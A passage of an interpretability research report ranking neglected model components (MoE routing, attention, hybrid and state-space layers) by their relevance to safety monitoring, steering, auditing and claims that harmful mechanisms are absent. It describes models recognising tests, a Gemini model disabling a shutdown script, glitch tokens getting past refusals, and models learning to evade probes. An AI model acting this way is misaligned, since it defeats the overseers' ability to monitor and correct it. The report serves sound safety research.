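| Case | Main cause of neglect | Tractability shown so far | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Breaks the additive sum, so researchers hold it fixed | High in GPT-2, where models can learn to work without it | Models above 1.5 billion parameters and designs with extra normalization |
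| Embeddings and position encodings | Reliance on GPT-2, which has no rotary encoding | High for embeddings, moderate for rotary encodings | Few models differ only in how they encode position |
| Attention patterns | Nonlinear scores and costly dictionaries | Moderate, mostly on single prompts | No simple units that reproduce a whole attention layer |
| What experts represent | Late small models and slow tool support | Moderate, since labels predict only part of an expert's use | No fair comparison of neurons, experts and paths |
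| Expert routing in causal tests | Real technical difficulty | High for testing one edit, low for predicting many | Estimating switches costs more than running the edits |
| State-space models | Habit, reinforced by missing tools | High for existing methods, low for the recurrent state | Working out how the model uses what the state holds |
| Hybrid models | Recent arrival | Moderate, mainly on artificial lookup tasks | Natural questions and the roles of single layers |

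The split rating for routing reflects two uses of patching. A researcher who suspects a particular expert can replace it, let the model choose later experts freely, and measure the result in one run. Searching for a circuit is much harder because the researcher doesn't know which experts to test. Barez and colleagues point out that the many possible paths through experts enlarge this search. Attribution patching makes such searches computationally feasible in dense models, but MoE models don't yet have an equally efficient and reliable substitute.

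## How much the gaps matter for safety

Interpretability has four main uses in AI safety: monitoring deployed models, steering or editing their behavior, auditing them before release, and supporting claims that a harmful mechanism is absent. Monitoring depends least on knowing what each component does, and claims of absence depend on it most.

### Monitoring with probes

A probe on the residual stream takes only a vector as input, so its score doesn't depend on whether dense feed-forward layers, mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers or recurrent layers produced that vector. Developers train a new probe for each model, and they can do so without knowing how the model routes tokens or updates its state.

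Probes on large production models support this argument. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that Google DeepMind researchers trained on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes classified the requests about as accurately as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

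*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Reflection AI's Beam-501B-A23B. The model's name suggests an MoE that uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters on each token. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and receives no information about experts or routing. It compresses the residual stream at each token and updates a small memory, so each score also reflects earlier tokens. With alarm thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in test sessions, while Kimi K3, a language model that read the text instead, caught 72.7%. However, the probe had the advantage of training on about a million labeled passages, and the language models tested did better on isolated requests at low false-alarm rates.

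The known failures of these probes also have little to do with neglected components. The Gemini probes did poorly on long prompts when researchers had trained them only on short ones, partly because averaging over tokens dilutes a brief harmful passage. If 10 tokens out of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.005 but the maximum is 5. Probes that used a maximum did better on long prompts.

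Attackers who adapt to a probe are harder to stop, and the Gemini techniques did not significantly reduce their success. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the share that succeeded without triggering an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But those attackers got no feedback from the probe, so the test does not show how well the probe would resist someone trying to evade it.

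Recurrent states are a partial exception. Wang and Reid's "Seattle" example showed that a concept can stay readable in the state while it fades from the residual stream for several tokens, and a probe that reads only the stream could miss it during those tokens. But the state can influence the output only by adding to the stream, so a probe that reads every token can still detect the concept when the model uses it. The main risk is that the probe detects the concept late, or that the model has by then turned it into something the probe can't detect.

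### Steering and editing

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream, so researchers can use it, too, without knowing which components produced the stream. The best-known safety example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The rate of misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the simpler vector.

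That result does not depend on understanding the intermediate steps, because the researchers measured the model's behavior. If steering changes which experts run, the rerouting is part of the measured effect. The gaps matter more for predicting what a vector will do in untested situations. For example, a large vector increases the normalization divisor, which weakens everything else that later layers read. In a recurrent model, a vector added at one token can also enter the state and keep affecting the model after the steering stops.

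Some limits of steering would remain even if researchers understood every component. Barez and colleagues note that steering vectors often work less well on tasks that differ from the examples used to build them. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, in which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods.

Editing a model's weights depends much more on architecture. The fact-editing method ROME uses patching to choose which feed-forward layer's output matrix to change. PISCES, a newer method, removes a whole concept. It finds the concept's features with a sparse autoencoder, identifies the columns of the output matrices that activate them, and rewrites those columns with the features reversed. Barez and colleagues report that PISCES reduces accuracy on the concept to near chance and largely preserves other abilities.

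A dense model has one such matrix per layer, whereas Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128, one per expert. In that model, the expert with the largest average effect on factual recall had the largest effect in fewer than half of individual cases. An edit to one expert could therefore leave dangerous knowledge available through others, or work on one phrasing of a question and fail on another that the router sends to different experts. Testing this inference from how routing works would require checking each edit on many phrasings and recording which experts ran.

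### Auditing a model before release

Anthropic now uses feature analysis routinely in its audits. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes analyses of the model's internal activations. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The autoencoder's features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Another page of the summary, *Section 4b*, describes an automated pipeline that periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and used features for deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness.

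In the November 2026 audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the interpretability readings connected the model's awareness to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behavior.

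An audit can detect such a feature without a theory of experts or recurrent states. An autoencoder trained on a single layer can still pick up what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, unless a later layer has removed it. It would miss features that first appear in the last third of the model.

The neglected parts matter more when auditors try to explain a feature's role. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that Anthropic identified causally important features with gradients. In an MoE model, gradients miss the effect of switching experts. Whether this problem affects Anthropic's models depends on their architecture. Attention is a more general obstacle. A graph with fixed attention patterns might show that a "this is a test" feature changed the answer, but not why the model attended to the words that revealed the test. An auditor needs that explanation to build a less recognizable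 test.

Many audit questions can be answered without looking inside the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Barez and colleagues also report that current tools for reading activations have not clearly made AI agents better at auditing other models.

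### Claiming that a harmful mechanism is absent

A probe is useful if it catches most misuse, and a steering vector is useful if it changes behavior. But a claim that a model has no mechanism for deception is false if researchers have overlooked even one.

Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit. The circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend stating the coverage in the claim, for example that no such circuit appeared among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores. Even within the examined part, a convincing feature label does not show what the feature does, and a circuit sufficient for a behavior may have backups. An analysis based on a substitute network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a set of transcoders, can also miss mechanisms that exist only in the original model.

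Neglected architectures make it easy to overstate how much of a model an analysis covers. Qwen3.5, for example, has three linear-attention layers for every softmax-attention layer. In a 32-layer hybrid with that ratio, all 32 layers can move information between tokens. Only 8 of them have softmax attention patterns to trace, so tracing every pattern perfectly would cover only a quarter of the layers.

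An analyst who skips three quarters of a model's layers may not miss three quarters of the important information, and only experiments can show how much the omission matters. In the hybrids that Afendulev and colleagues tested, retrieval depended on the softmax-attention layers, while the recurrent state carried the instruction about which language to use. An instruction to behave differently under some condition might also persist in the recurrent state, but they did not test this.

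Expert routing adds a different coverage problem, because most of an MoE model's feed-forward parameters do nothing on any given token. Suppose a harmful mechanism runs only when the router selects a certain combination of experts, which happens on a fraction p of tokens. If an audit examines n tokens and each is an independent draw, the chance that the mechanism never runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/10,000 and n = 5,000, the chance of a miss is 61%. The audit would need about 30,000 tokens to bring it below 5%. Real tokens are not independent, and a mechanism with an unusual trigger could activate far less often on ordinary text. Behavioral tests of dense models also miss rare triggers, but an analyst can examine every feed-forward layer of a dense model on any prompt. In an MoE model, activations from one prompt give no information about the experts that did not run.

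Safety behavior can depend on which experts a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens to. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) links refusal to particular experts, although most experts were active on both harmless and harmful prompts.

Closing these gaps would not be enough to justify a strong claim that a model has no hidden mechanisms. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available measures of understanding. Researchers therefore cannot rule out such mechanisms even in the small dense models they have studied most.

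Developers already state such claims as probabilities and support them with several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely" in its models. It cites experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, the training processes Anthropic used, and its alignment assessment. An error in the internal analysis would weaken the argument but leave it with some support.

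### The pragmatic and ambitious views

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability should aim for full understanding, and their answer affects which gaps they should study.

On the pragmatic view, interpretability researchers should choose a safety problem, find a task on current models that measures progress on it, and use the simplest method that works. Google DeepMind's team came to this view partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team judged progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but it learned more from testing whether they helped with a task. For example, the team had expected probes built on autoencoder features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

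By this standard, studying a neglected component is worthwhile only if it helps with some safety task. The same applies to removing normalization from GPT-2, and the team does not count GPT-2 small among the settings likely to be useful. But the team also considers less explored settings more promising, because easy discoveries remain there. The pragmatic view therefore supports studying the MoE and hybrid models that developers deploy, starting with tasks where probes, steering and prompting fail.

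Gao defends the ambitious goal of explaining completely how networks compute. Gao argues that behavior alone may not distinguish a well-behaved model from one hiding its aims. Gao also argues that future systems may differ greatly from current ones, and that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. Gao points to progress since the 26-head indirect-object circuit. In models trained to have few connections, researchers can now explain behaviors of similar complexity with about six neurons and attention channels (a channel is one of the 64 dimensions inside a GPT-2 head). These are new models built to be easier to interpret, so the result does not yet explain existing ones.

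On this view, every component matters, including normalization and embeddings, and it is reasonable to start with small models and leave frontier architectures for later, as long as the methods eventually extend to them. Gao's next goal is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1.

A commenter on Gao's post replied that no one could hold every detail of a large model in mind, and that backup components undermine even approximate answers. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2025 that he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that simple monitors give models an incentive to hide what the monitors detect. If developers train against a probe, the model may learn to avoid the probe's direction without changing its behavior. An explanation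 of the whole mechanism might be harder to evade.

The disagreement over whether full understanding is achievable matters most for claims that something is absent from a model. If full understanding is out of reach, developers should list the unexamined parts as exclusions and rely on other evidence to cover them. If it is achievable, those parts still need to be examined. Either way, developers first have to know which parts they left out.

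### Which gaps to close first

The ranking below is a judgment based mainly on how widely current leading models use a part and how much audits and claims that something is absent from a model depend on it, and then on how soon researchers could make useful progress.

| Rank | Gap | Safety relevance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert routing in causal tests | High | High for single edits, low for searches |
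| 2 | Attention patterns | High | Moderate |
| 3 | Hybrid models | Moderate, and rising with adoption | Moderate |
| 4 | Embeddings and position encodings | Moderate for glitch tokens, low for the rest | High for glitch tokens, moderate for position |
| 5 | What experts represent | Moderate | Moderate |
| 6 | State-space models without attention | Low at present | High for existing methods, low for the state |
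| 7 | Layer normalization | Low | High in GPT-2, unknown in large models |

Expert routing comes first because the leading models with known architectures are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, and a causal test can give the wrong answer without any sign of failure if researchers ignore a change in which experts the model uses. Running important edits under both free and fixed routing is part of the remedy and takes little extra work. Developing efficient searches for unknown circuits will take longer.

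Attention patterns rank second because every leading transformer uses attention, and an explanation that doesn't cover why a head attended where it did is missing the cause that auditors often want. Methods for explaining attention patterns exist, but they mostly explain one prompt at a time.

Hybrid models could quickly become a higher priority. They are already the most urgent gap for a developer about to release one, because a standard attention analysis would miss most of the layers that move information between tokens. Pure state-space models are a lower priority because the ones researchers have studied are relatively small, but methods for reading their states should also help with hybrids.

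The gap in research on embeddings matters more for safety than the gap on what experts represent, because glitch tokens can get harmful requests past refusals and replacing those tokens greatly reduces the problem. Developers can do this without understanding the rest of the model. Labels for what each expert represents would help most with editing the model, but an auditor can often use features from the layer's combined output instead.

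Normalization ranks last mainly because its errors are easy to check. A researcher who doubts a score from direct logit attribution can measure the true direct effect instead. Ease of checking would not justify ranking it last for someone who holds the ambitious view, because a complete explanation has to include the divisor. They might start with attention patterns and normalization in a small model and leave MoE and hybrid models for later.
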